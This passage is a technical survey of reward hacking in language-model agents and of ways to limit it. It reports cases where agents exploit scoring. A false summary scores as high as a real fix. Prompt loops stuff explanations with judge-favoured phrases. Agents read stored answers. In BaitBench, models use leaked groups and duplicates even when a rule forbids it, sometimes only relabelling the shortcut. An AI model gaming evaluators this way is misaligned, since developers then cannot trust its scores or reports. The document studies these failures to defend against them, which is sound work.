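If the formula leaves out the discount factor γ, an agent can gain by moving back and forth between states. Suppose γ is 0.9 but the developer rewards the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Moving from a score of 0.3 to 0.6 gains 0.3, and moving back loses 0.3 one step later, which counts as 0.27 after discounting. The agent gains 0.03 from the loop. With the correct formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the move up gains 0.24 and the move back loses 0.33, which counts as 0.297, for a net loss of 0.057. The agent would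 lose the same amount by staying at 0.3 for two steps, so it has nothing to gain from the loop.

The potential must also be zero after the last step. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language-model agent, sets out this condition for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the potential may otherwise vary over time. The expected total then equals the expected task reward minus the average starting potential. However, the paper's experiments set the potential to zero throughout and rewarded only the final result.

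The score subtracted when the agent leaves a situation must also be the one added when it arrived. Suppose a judge scores a log at 0.7 after one step, then scores the same log at 0.5 when calculating the next change. The two scores don't cancel, and the agent keeps the extra 0.2. Retraining the evaluator between the two scores could have the same effect.

Some recent systems use a language model to provide the potential. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), the language model writes a progress function for each subtask, and the agent receives the change in overall progress plus a reward for success. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) contrasts this kind of reward with those in systems such as Eureka, which do not have the required form. If the language model in a system like Eureka misdescribes the task, the agent's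 best policy may change.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. If the potential is built correctly, the theorem rules out such exploitation only for an optimal policy. An agent that finds a false high score is rewarded at once and loses the gain only when the task ends. A training run that stops early, or gives too little weight to distant rewards, could therefore leave the agent still pursuing false scores.

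### When score changes are the only reward

The guarantee assumes that the agent also receives a reward for the true task, but developers often use a progress evaluator because they have no such reward. If they reward only changes in score and set the final potential to zero, every policy earns the same total, −Φ(s₀), and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. To make the total depend on what the agent does, they have to leave the final score in it.

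The calendar bug shows the difference. The wrong edit scored 0.35, and the real fix and the false summary both scored 0.80. Suppose a working program earns a true reward of 1, with no discounting.

| Reward | Real fix | False summary | No further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward and score changes, final potential zero | 0.65 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Score changes only, final potential zero | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
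| Score changes only, final score kept | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

In the last row, the total is the final score minus the first. The agent can't gain reward by going in a loop, but a falsely high final score is rewarded as much as a real fix. Since the first score is the same for all attempts, training on the changes favours the same attempts as training on the final score. The agent can therefore still over-optimise that score, as it can with a reward model that scores a finished answer.

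*Tev* (2026), a system for training agents on long tasks, keeps the final score because its designers want a failed attempt that gets most of the way to earn more than one that achieves nothing. They therefore give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same across the whole task. To limit the damage, they set the score to 1 exactly when an automatic check of the result passes, so any passing attempt earns more than any failing one. A failed attempt can still gain from an inflated score, but it can't earn more than a successful one unless the check is wrong.

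### Signed progress on a sealed test

Rewarding changes in score is safer when the final measurement is hard to falsify. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, examine this for an agent that chooses what to train on and is rewarded by the improvement in its model's predictions on a sealed test. The test is fixed in advance, and the agent can't choose, alter or inspect its contents.

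Let L(θ) be the model's average prediction error, or loss, over all the cases the test is meant to represent, where θ stands for the current state of the model. A lower loss is better. The reward at step t is

r_t = L(θ_{t−1}) − L(θ_t),

which is negative when the model gets worse. These rewards telescope, so their total is L(θ₀) − L(θ_T), the true improvement from start to finish. The agent can't keep earning reward while its performance stagnates.

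A real test has a finite number of cases, so the measured loss differs somewhat from L. Suppose the difference is never more than Δ for any model state the agent can reach. The measured starting loss may then be up to Δ too high and the measured final loss up to Δ too low, so the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ. This bound does not grow with the number of steps, because the measurement errors at intermediate steps cancel along with the losses.

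For a test with n independent cases, a loss between 0 and R, and N possible model states, Mittal and Gupta give the bound

Δ ≤ R √(log(2N/δ) / (2n)),

which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With R = 4.6, n = 512, N = 100 and δ = 0.05, Δ is at most 0.41 and the allowance is 0.83. With a million possible states, the allowance rises only to 1.20. But a neural network may be able to reach so many states that the bound becomes useless, especially if it can memorise the test cases.

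They tested the theorem's conditions on puzzles in which a model has to transform coloured grids, running each comparison 20 times. In one, the model moved back and forth between better and worse states. The signed rewards added up to −0.072 on average, which matched the slight overall decline in performance. When they ignored losses, the same kind of cycle earned 1.417, because the model was in effect rewarded for relearning what it had forgotten.

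In another comparison, they measured progress on the data the agent had chosen for training. The total was between 29.0 and 30.0, while the improvement on the sealed test was only 0.72 to 0.74, so measuring on the agent's own data overstated its progress about 40-fold. When they biased the choice of data as far as the experiment allowed, performance on the sealed test fell slightly.

Telescoping fails here because the measure changes at every step. Suppose an agent practises algebra and improves by 0.5, but gets worse at geometry by 0.5. It then practises geometry and the reverse happens. If the reward covers only the subject just practised, the agent receives 0.5 each time and can continue indefinitely, though a fixed test covering both subjects would show no progress. A repair agent could collect reward in the same way if its evaluator scored only the file just edited, since a fix in one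 file may break another.

Signed progress also discourages an agent from spending its time on noise. Mittal and Gupta mixed 24 types of learnable puzzle with 8 types of random output that no model could predict. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors, a common way to encourage curiosity, spent 50.4% of its training on the random types. An agent rewarded for signed progress on the sealed test spent 21.9%, slightly below the 25% that choosing evenly would give. The effect on accuracy was smaller. Accuracy on the cells that mattered was 38.7% with signed progress, 33.8% with the curiosity reward and 37.6% when puzzles were chosen evenly.

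The theorem concerns improvement on the test, which may leave out something that users need. The evaluator's score also has to stay within Δ of true progress in every state the agent can reach, which is hard to ensure for a learned evaluator. If it does, rewarding changes in the score overstates the agent's progress by at most 2Δ. But an evaluator that gives 0.80 to a false summary when the program is no nearer to working is off by 0.80. That makes 2Δ at least 1.60, which is more than any agent could gain from changes in a score that runs from 0 to 1.

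## Agents that revise their work against a language-model judge

An agent can over-optimise without any change to its weights. It revises a text, prompt or program, and a language-model judge scores the new version. The system keeps whichever version scored higher and starts the next revision from it.

Like a revision loop, best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but its attempts are independent. In a revision loop, each attempt builds on an earlier one that scored well, and the judge often returns written comments along with the score. Suppose the comments ask the repair agent to cover edge cases more fully. The agent can test more edge cases or write more about them, and writing is easier. If the score rises either way, the loop keeps the change. After a few rounds, the agent may have a log that best-of-n would need a huge number of attempts to produce.

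Revising an agent's instructions affects all its later work, and the effect is harder to limit than with best-of-n sampling. Choosing the best of 26 attempts changes the agent's behaviour by a KL divergence of at most 2.3. Wahi points out that limiting a prompt's length gives no comparable guarantee, because a single added line can change most of an agent's answers.

Wahi also warns that a prompt can make an exploit more common before selection amplifies it. If one answer in 1,000 contains the exploit, about 2% of 20-answer batches will include it. If a new prompt raises the rate to one answer in 20, about 64% of batches will.

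### Essays revised over five rounds

Two studies from 2024 called this effect in-context reward hacking. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Alexander Pan and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise tweets to attract more engagement. The tweets also became more toxic, a side effect separate from the model's goal. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, by Jane Pan, He and colleagues, instead looked for a gap between the score and the goal itself.

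The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, with a different prompt for each role. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, then the author rewrote it. People with a background in the humanities then scored every version with the same rubric. Three people read each version, and nobody saw more than one version from the same sequence.

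The judge's scores for the revised essays rose well above the human scores. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed level. People saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. In one sample, the judge asked for deeper reflection, and the author added two general sentences about trust and collaboration to the end of the essay. The depth score rose from 7 to 9. When the author then returned the same text unchanged, the score dropped to 8, so chance can account for part of such a gain.

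The history that author and judge share seems to matter more than their being the same model. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two make the same mistakes because they are the same model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because when GPT-3.5 scored each version without seeing the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ones. When author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, but when one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

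The gap was smaller with GPT-4 in both roles, and human scores were rising again by the later rounds. The experiment covers one kind of writing and two models that are now old. It suggests a simple precaution, having the judge score each version in a fresh conversation, but this would not remove a bias that the judge has in every conversation.

### Prompts revised in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt-revision loops on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. One model diagnosed the agent's failures and another drafted a change to the agent's prompt. The system then reran the test cases and kept the change if the pass rate had not fallen. Wahi lists eleven ways the evaluation went wrong.

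In the compliance work, reasoning scores rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. It had to decide whether a contract clause broke the rules, quote the offending text and explain the decision, and a judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. It once failed an agent that had correctly flagged a revenue target in a services agreement, because the explanation lacked a standard phrase. In response, the optimiser had the agent open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of such terms.

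Some of the explanations that now passed may already have been sound, since the judge had been failing correct ones over their wording. But the preamble was added to every explanation, right or wrong, so a pass was no longer good evidence of sound reasoning. The size of the rise is also hard to interpret. None of the compliance suites had more than 19 cases, and no single total of 19 or fewer can give both percentages. The two figures probably pool several suites or cover different numbers of explanations.

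Another failure came from the software around the judge. In an early prototype, the judge rated code from 1 to 5, and the loop revised its prompt to bring the ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One revision replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no ratings, and the software recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the prompt with no rubric.

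A constant rating of 3 can have a lower average error than the original judge because that judge was too generous. Suppose three programs deserve 1, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. Its average error is 1.67. Giving all three a 3 reduces the error to 1.0, although the ratings no longer separate good code from bad.

In the worst case, the judge worked as intended but relied on a wrong label, so a more accurate judge would not have prevented the failure. A program that turned reviewers' feedback into labels looked for a particular piece of text and, if it was missing, marked the clause as compliant, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge counted this as a false alarm because the label was wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's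 prompt, so the agent matched the label better but did its job worse.

Agents in some early runs also scored 100% by reading stored answers.

These are observations from a working system, not a controlled study. The suites had between 9 and 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. All the models came from one proprietary family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. Wahi came across the failures while pursuing other goals, so the list doesn't show how common each one is.

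On the largest suite, the loop's gains carried over to new cases. A round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases it used and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 it had not used. The similar gains suggest that the improvement did not come from memorising cases. However, a language-model judge scored both sets, so the comparison could miss a change in wording that raised the judge's scores on both.

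### Gains that carry over to a second judge

A second judge can show whether a gain depends on the peculiarities of the first. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues tested this with questions from Swiss law exams in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026). A model answered the questions, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 100. The model then examined the answers that had scored worse than with the original prompt and revised its own prompt. After six rounds, the researchers tested the final prompt on 2,541 new questions. They did this with four answering models and two judges, one lenient and one strict.

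| Judge used for optimisation | Gain with the lenient judge | Gain with the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4.2 to 6.7 points | 3.5 to 12.1 points |
| Strict | 1.0 to 5.8 points | 2.8 to 6.0 points |

Gains made against the lenient judge carried over well to the strict judge. For three of the four models, prompts optimised against the lenient judge scored higher with the strict judge than prompts optimised against the strict judge itself. The strict judge's feedback led to prompts full of details from particular cases, such as a warning not to stray from a named defamation article to two other named offences.

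This is more encouraging than the compliance example, but the two judges may share a preference for long, well-organised answers. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible. All the improved answers were also longer. Without human grades for the rest, the experiment can't show whether scores rose because of better legal reasoning or because of that shared preference.

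### Optional shortcuts in BaitBench

Revision loops can also over-optimise an exact numerical score. Such loops produced the programs in *SpecBench* that improved on public tests but not on the real tasks. That result comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, which covered three frontier models and five agent configurations.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the agent can choose whether to exploit the score. Seven agents wrote programs to predict a value from tables of numbers. Each agent edited its program, ran a fixed evaluator on a public test set and kept the edit if the score improved. Every task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on a held-out set that the agent never saw.

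In one task, the rows came in groups, as if each group came from a single user. The listed features explained about 40% of the variation in the value, an offset specific to each group explained another 40%, and the rest was noise. The same groups appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a group's offset instead of predicting it. The held-out set contained only new groups, whose offsets were unknown. In another task, each public test row was a near-copy of several training rows and had exactly the same answer. In the last task, the labels were random, with two equally likely values, so no legitimate method could do better than 50%.

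Two language-model judges read each agent's program, logs, and scores on the public and held-out sets. They counted a run as reward hacking if the submitted program used the shortcut or had the gap between public and held-out scores that the shortcut would produce. The judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. People also labelled 31 runs, mostly difficult ones, and each judge matched the human labels on 19 of the 25 runs that had clear verdicts.

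On average, the two judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Kimi K2.5 hacked least often, in 20.8% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 most often, in 76.1%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, the rate was 46.8%. Hacking was most common on the group task, at 82.5%, and least common on the coin-flip task, at 16.3%.

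In half the runs, the researchers added a validity rule to the prompt. Under this rule, the agent had to report any leaked data, duplicates, overlapping groups or similar shortcuts, and could not count an improvement that depended on them.

| Agent | Reward hacking without the rule | Reward hacking with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
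| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

GPT-5.4 accounts for most of the reduction. Apart from a smaller fall for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the other changes could be chance.

The figures without the rule are open to dispute because an analyst might reasonably use group averages if the same users were going to return, and the instructions told the agents that the goal was simply to get the best score. The rule names overlapping groups and duplicates, so the 54.0% is stronger evidence that agents disregard what a developer wants.

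The rule often changed how agents described a shortcut without changing the program they submitted. Among matched pairs of runs that involved hacking both with and without the rule, agents called their method invalid or questionable in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% of runs with it. Prasad and colleagues also had agents label each experiment as valid or invalid before submitting. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the hacking rate was 56.3% with the labels and 55.6% without them.

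### Rewriting the judge's instructions

If instructing the agent achieves little, a developer might try giving the judge better instructions. Over six rounds, Wahi revised the instructions for the judge that rated code. This judge was too lenient. For example, it scored a service 4 out of 5 for robustness even though the service kept allocating memory without releasing it. A human expert scored it 1. The table shows how closely the judge's ratings matched the reference ratings for 54 code repositories.

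| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added reasoning checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a related interface defect | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

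Only the last change clearly helped, and it did not alter the rubric's wording. A language model writes its output in order, so its reasons can influence the score only if it writes them first. Otherwise they can only justify a score it has already given.

The improvement is small. Agreement rose from 23 repositories in round 5 to 28 in round 6, but it was already 25 with the original rubric. Even if the new order corrected five ratings and made no others wrong, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The fall in average error makes the improvement more credible.

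The reference ratings are another weakness. Engineers rated only 15 of the repositories, and the ratings for the other 39 came from a model adjusted to match the engineers' ratings. The final prompt reached 80% agreement on a subset of 15 used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, had more success rewriting rubrics. Their judges rated shop chatbots' replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. In one of their methods, a stronger model periodically wrote twelve new rubrics based on recent human ratings, and the system adopted the best one if it beat the current prompt. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, a medium-sized version of this method reduced the average error by 58% compared with the original prompt. Rewriting a rubric can therefore help, despite Wahi's failed rounds.

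The gain depended on the conversations staying similar. When the researchers abruptly changed the mix of human scores in the stream, the same judge's error became 12% higher than with the original prompt. After further revisions, it was 25% lower again. Some other methods lost less after the change. These figures are medians of three runs.

Neither study tested whether an agent could exploit the improved judge, and Wahi notes that closer agreement on ordinary work does not rule this out. A revision loop also changes the work being judged, since each accepted revision moves that work towards whatever the judge scores highly. The judges in *PromptOps* recovered because every reply immediately received a human rating, but a developer with ratings that fast would have much less need for a judge.

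## What bounding the score does

Few developers can keep correcting a judge with fresh human ratings. Limiting the score is much easier, since it takes a line or two of code and no new data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists bounded rewards among the ways to stop optimisation from amplifying a proxy's flaws, though bounding the reward does not remove those flaws.

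"Bounding" can mean four different operations, and each leaves something unlimited. In the table, an episode is one attempt at a task.

| Operation | Example | What has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capping one score | Replace every score above 3 with 3 | The number of scores the agent collects |
| Squashing one score | Pass it through the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 | The number of scores the agent collects |
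| Limiting the total over an episode | Arrange the step rewards so that they can't add up to more than 1 | The number of episodes in which the agent earns the full total by an exploit |
| Limiting the influence on each update | Restrict how far one training update can change an action's probability | The number of updates |

### Bounded scores and unlimited totals

Keeping each step's score between 0 and 1 does not limit an agent's total score, because the agent can add more steps, as in the padded solution to the sequence problem. If every step scores at least ε > 0, the total exceeds any limit M once the agent has taken more than M/ε steps.

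Discounting limits the total reward. With a discount factor of γ, rewards of at most 1 per step can't add up to more than 1/(1 − γ). But this limit is loose, at 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999, a value some developers use for language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a developer might need to cap the total reward rather than the reward at each step.

### What a limit on one score secures

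A cap on the score limits how much a rare exploit can raise an agent's average. Suppose an agent's ordinary work scores 0.3 on average. If an exploit scores 1,000, the agent can raise its average to 0.8 by using the exploit in only 0.05% of attempts. A developer who reads 20 logs has a 1% chance of seeing it. If no score can exceed 1, the agent has to use the exploit in 71% of attempts to reach the same average, and the developer will almost certainly see it. A cap also prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues found for heavy-tailed scores, in which a policy gets an enormous average score while hardly changing its behaviour.

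Even with a bounded score, an agent can benefit from exploits that earn an ordinary high score every time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that closes its eyes so that it sees no dirt. Its score is no higher than that of a robot in a clean room, so a cap would not lower it.

The limit on the evaluator's error is loose for the same reason. If the score and true progress both run from 0 to 1, the error can't exceed 1, which is the full length of the scale. The score in the calendar example was bounded from the start, and the false summary still got 0.80. Capping the score at 0.70 would give the false summary and the real fix the same score.

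### A cap on the exploit example

Squashing has no effect on best-of-n. The sigmoid always rises, so the output with the highest score before squashing also has the highest score afterwards. In the earlier example, where one output in 1,000 is an exploit with a score of 10 and true progress V of −1, choosing the best of 1,000 outputs gives an expected V of 0.21 with or without squashing.

A hard cap does change the choice, because it creates ties. Wahi defines best-of-n so that the system picks at random among the outputs that tie for the highest score. Suppose the developer caps the score at 3. Ordinary scores are normal with variance 2, so the chance that an ordinary output reaches the cap is

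q = P(Z > 3/√2) = 0.0169,

where Z is normal with variance 1. A batch of 1,000 contains about 17 such outputs, and the chance that it contains none is negligible. Before capping, these outputs score 3.51 on average. Half of that is progress, so their expected V is 1.75.

If a share p of all outputs are exploits, their share of the outputs at the cap is

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

For p = 0.001, this share is 5.6%, and the expected V of the chosen output is 0.944 × 1.75 − 0.056 = 1.60. For p = 0.05, the share is 75.6%, and the expected V is 0.244 × 1.75 − 0.756 = −0.33.

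The same calculation with 1,000 outputs gives these values of expected V for other caps. For a cap of 4, the calculation also accounts for batches in which no output reaches the cap.

| Cap on the score | No exploits | Exploits 1 in 1,000 | Exploits 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.29 | 0.21 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 2.18 | 1.27 | −0.86 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.60 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

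When exploits are rare, the cap at 3 recovers most of the lost progress. It also stops the decline as the number of outputs grows, because a larger batch adds exploits and good outputs that score at the cap in the same proportion. With 5,000 outputs, expected V stays at 1.60 with the cap, compared with −0.98 without it.

Capping the score also prevents the system from distinguishing good outputs from excellent ones, so without any exploits, the cap at 3 lowers expected V from 2.29 to 1.75. The best cap also depends on how common exploits are, which the developer usually doesn't know. Among the caps in the table, 3 is the best when exploits are 1 in 1,000, but it does worse than picking at random when they are 1 in 20. A single revision of the agent's prompt could make exploits that much more common, as in Wahi's earlier example.

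Even when an exploit and a successful honest attempt earn the same capped score, reinforcement learning can favour the exploit because it reaches the cap more often. Suppose an honest attempt at a repair reaches the cap of 3 in 60% of cases and scores 0 in the rest, while a false summary reaches the cap every time. Honest attempts then average 1.8, compared with 3 for false summaries.

### Squashing the score during training

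Squashing the score with a sigmoid can change which policy training favours, because training compares averages. Suppose one policy always scores 2, and another scores 10 in 30% of attempts and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 3. After the sigmoid, the first averages 0.88 and the second only 0.65. A policy that scores 10 every time would still come first, with an average of 0.99995.

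Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a related function from the way reward models learn. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the predicted probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's score and r_ref is the reference's. They use the logarithm of this probability as the reward:

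u = log σ(r − r_ref).

The logarithm follows from their goal, a policy that behaves as the original would if it gave only good responses. By Bayes' rule, that policy multiplies the original probability of each response by the probability that the response is good. Training with a KL penalty of strength β instead multiplies the original probability by e^(u/β). With β = 1, the two policies are the same when u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

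The function is nearly a straight line well below the reference and flattens out above it. Few readers would notice the difference between responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, and a learned model probably can't measure it reliably. But training on raw scores with β = 1 multiplies the second response's likelihood relative to the first by 10, compared with 1.01 for the transformed scores. The transformed score can't rise above 0 but has no lower limit, so a very bad response still gets as large a penalty as before.

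Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on a small version of the language model PaLM 2, which they trained to be helpful or harmless with a range of KL penalties. They judged the results with a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. On both measures, the transformed reward did better than the raw one at every KL divergence they compared. Models trained on the transformed reward also made less use of two shortcuts that the reward models favoured, formatting answers as lists and advising the user to see a professional. Since the comparison holds the divergence fixed, a smaller change in the policy can't explain the gain. But the larger reward model learned from the same human preferences as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors.

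Neither half of the transformation worked alone. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, because shifting all the scores for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made results worse. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so the same score can mean an excellent response to one prompt and a poor response to another. A log-sigmoid that flattens at the same score for every prompt therefore flattens too early for some and too late for others. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the original model's scores on each prompt.

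Squashing also helps when a developer adds up scores for several qualities, since a very high score on one can otherwise make up for a poor score on another. Suppose a repair agent is scored separately for correctness and clear explanation. Its first attempt has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality, while its second has a 45% chance on correctness and a 99% chance on explanation. The raw scores add up to the same total for both attempts. After the transformation, training with β = 1 favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

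### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two rules for a training reward. It should have a limit, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the predicted probability itself instead of its logarithm:

reward = (1/M) × (sum of σ(r − r_ref,m) over M reference responses).

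The reference responses come from the model before training, so the difference r − r_ref starts near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest, with a slope of 0.25. Once a response scores 5 points above the reference, the slope has fallen to 0.007, so raising the score further adds almost nothing to the reward.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. The reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the trained models' responses against the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates below correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

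| Reward during training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.00% |
| Raw score | 0.10% |
| Score clipped to a moving range | 0.00% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.56% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score (PAR) | 70.81% |

Training on the raw score ruined models. One model trained this way produced a meaningless string of technical and astronomical words when asked for slides about chip design in aerospace.

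The clipping result is weak evidence about fixed caps. The clipped reward was kept within one standard deviation of the running average, so its upper limit rose whenever the policy's scores did. Fu and colleagues separately tested fixed caps, replacing every score above the cap with the cap itself. Lower caps reduced the reward model's scores and improved the win rate.

Part of PAR's advantage may come from the size of the reward rather than its shape. Multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL penalty by c, so squeezing the reward into the range from 0 to 1 acts partly like a stronger penalty. Fu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty also raised the win rate. Min-max rescaling did almost as well as PAR even though it is linear at any moment and never levels off, which supports this explanation. The shape seems to matter more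 in longer training, since the win rate during a second pass through the data fell with min-max rescaling but held up with PAR.

Levelling off may help because the reward model's predictions become unreliable at high values. They matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to a predicted preference of about 0.8, but not above that. The sigmoid reduces the incentive to enter the unreliable range but doesn't remove it, since its slope at 0.8 is still 0.16, about two-thirds of its maximum.

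A limit on the reward also steadies the training process. Fu and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the total reward from each point in a response. Very large rewards make these predictions unstable, and the policy updates depend on them. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total can't exceed

1/(1 − γ)².

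With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, the theorem allows a variance of up to 1,000,000, so it guarantees little by itself. The actual limit is much tighter because the model receives the sigmoid reward only once, at the end of a response, and the variance of a number between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. The KL penalty, which applies to every token, adds some variance.

Further tests with PPO covered four base models and a different set of conversations. The win rates of Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B collapsed with the raw score but stayed stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward.

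PAR also made less difference under GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has no critic and compares several responses to the same prompt. When Llama3.1-8B was trained on the raw score, its win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as the score rose. With PAR it ended near 0.62, so bounding the score slowed over-optimisation but did not stop it. Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better with the raw score (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). These results are consistent with much of PAR's benefit coming from a steadier critic.

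Even where PAR prevented a collapse, the best model from each PAR run was little better than the best one trained on the raw score. PAR's main benefit is that it gives a developer more time to stop training while the model is still good. In these experiments the reward curve levelled off during that period, which was a usable signal to stop. A developer who can measure quality independently could get much of the same benefit by saving the model regularly and keeping the best version.

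### Clip and Delta

Squashing doesn't stop an agent from padding its work. Gao, Xu and colleagues designed Clip and Delta to address this by limiting the total score. In a solution with K steps, s_k is the evaluator's score for step k.

Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

reward for step k = min(s_k − η, 0).

With η = 0.9 (an invented value), the relevant steps in the padded solution, which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, would each earn 0. An empty step that scored 0.13 would earn −0.77. No step can earn more than 0, so padding never raises the total. But the total has no lower limit, and a sound solution with 20 steps that each scored 0.85 would lose a full point. An agent could avoid such losses by writing fewer, longer steps, much as the model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment stopped leaving blank lines.

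Delta subtracts the next step's score from the present one:

- s_k − s_(k+1) for every step before the last two
- s_(K−1) for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step, which the reward for a correct answer already covers.

The intermediate scores cancel, so these rewards add up to s₁, the score of the first step, no matter how many steps follow. The scores are subtracted in the opposite order from potential-based shaping, so a rising score earns negative rewards. The table shows a four-step solution. The last column gives each step's credit, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, excluding any reward for a correct answer.

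| Step | Score | Delta reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding increases would have given +0.30 for each of the first two rises. Delta credits each step before the last with that step's own score, regardless of later scores, and gives no reward for progress itself. An overrated step still receives too much credit, but the agent can't multiply the gain by adding steps.

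The limit is useful here because the agent also receives 5 points for a correct answer. With Delta, the step scores add at most 1 point, so a wrong solution earns no more than 1 and a correct one earns at least 5. The same limit would give much less protection if the evaluator's score were the agent's only reward.

Gao, Xu and colleagues tested both methods in the setting where summed step scores had reduced accuracy on the MATH benchmark to 11.16%. The first column gives results for answers built by always choosing the most probable next token, and the second for answers sampled from the model's probabilities.

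| Reward | Most probable answer | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

All three versions prevented the collapse. It is less clear whether the model then learned anything from the step scores. The combined method's lead of 0.86 points is 43 of the 5,000 test problems, in a single training run. Across six models, the combined method changed accuracy by −0.42 to +0.86 points compared with rewarding correct answers alone, and it helped in five cases. The gains on sampled answers were more consistent, ranging from 0.4 to 1.8 points across all six models.

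### Limiting each update

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and limit how much any one score changes the policy. PPO does this by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. Once an update has moved the ratio outside a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective.

This slows an exploit down, but the limit applies to each update separately. If an exploit is a single action with a probability of 0.1%, and each update multiplies that by 1.2, the probability passes 50% after 35 updates. The limit can also fail. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) finds that in flow-matching models, which generate images, the ratio is biased in a way that lets overconfident updates through, and the models then over-optimise.

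GRPO limits a score's influence by standardising it. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's effect on the update depends on its advantage,

A = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group).

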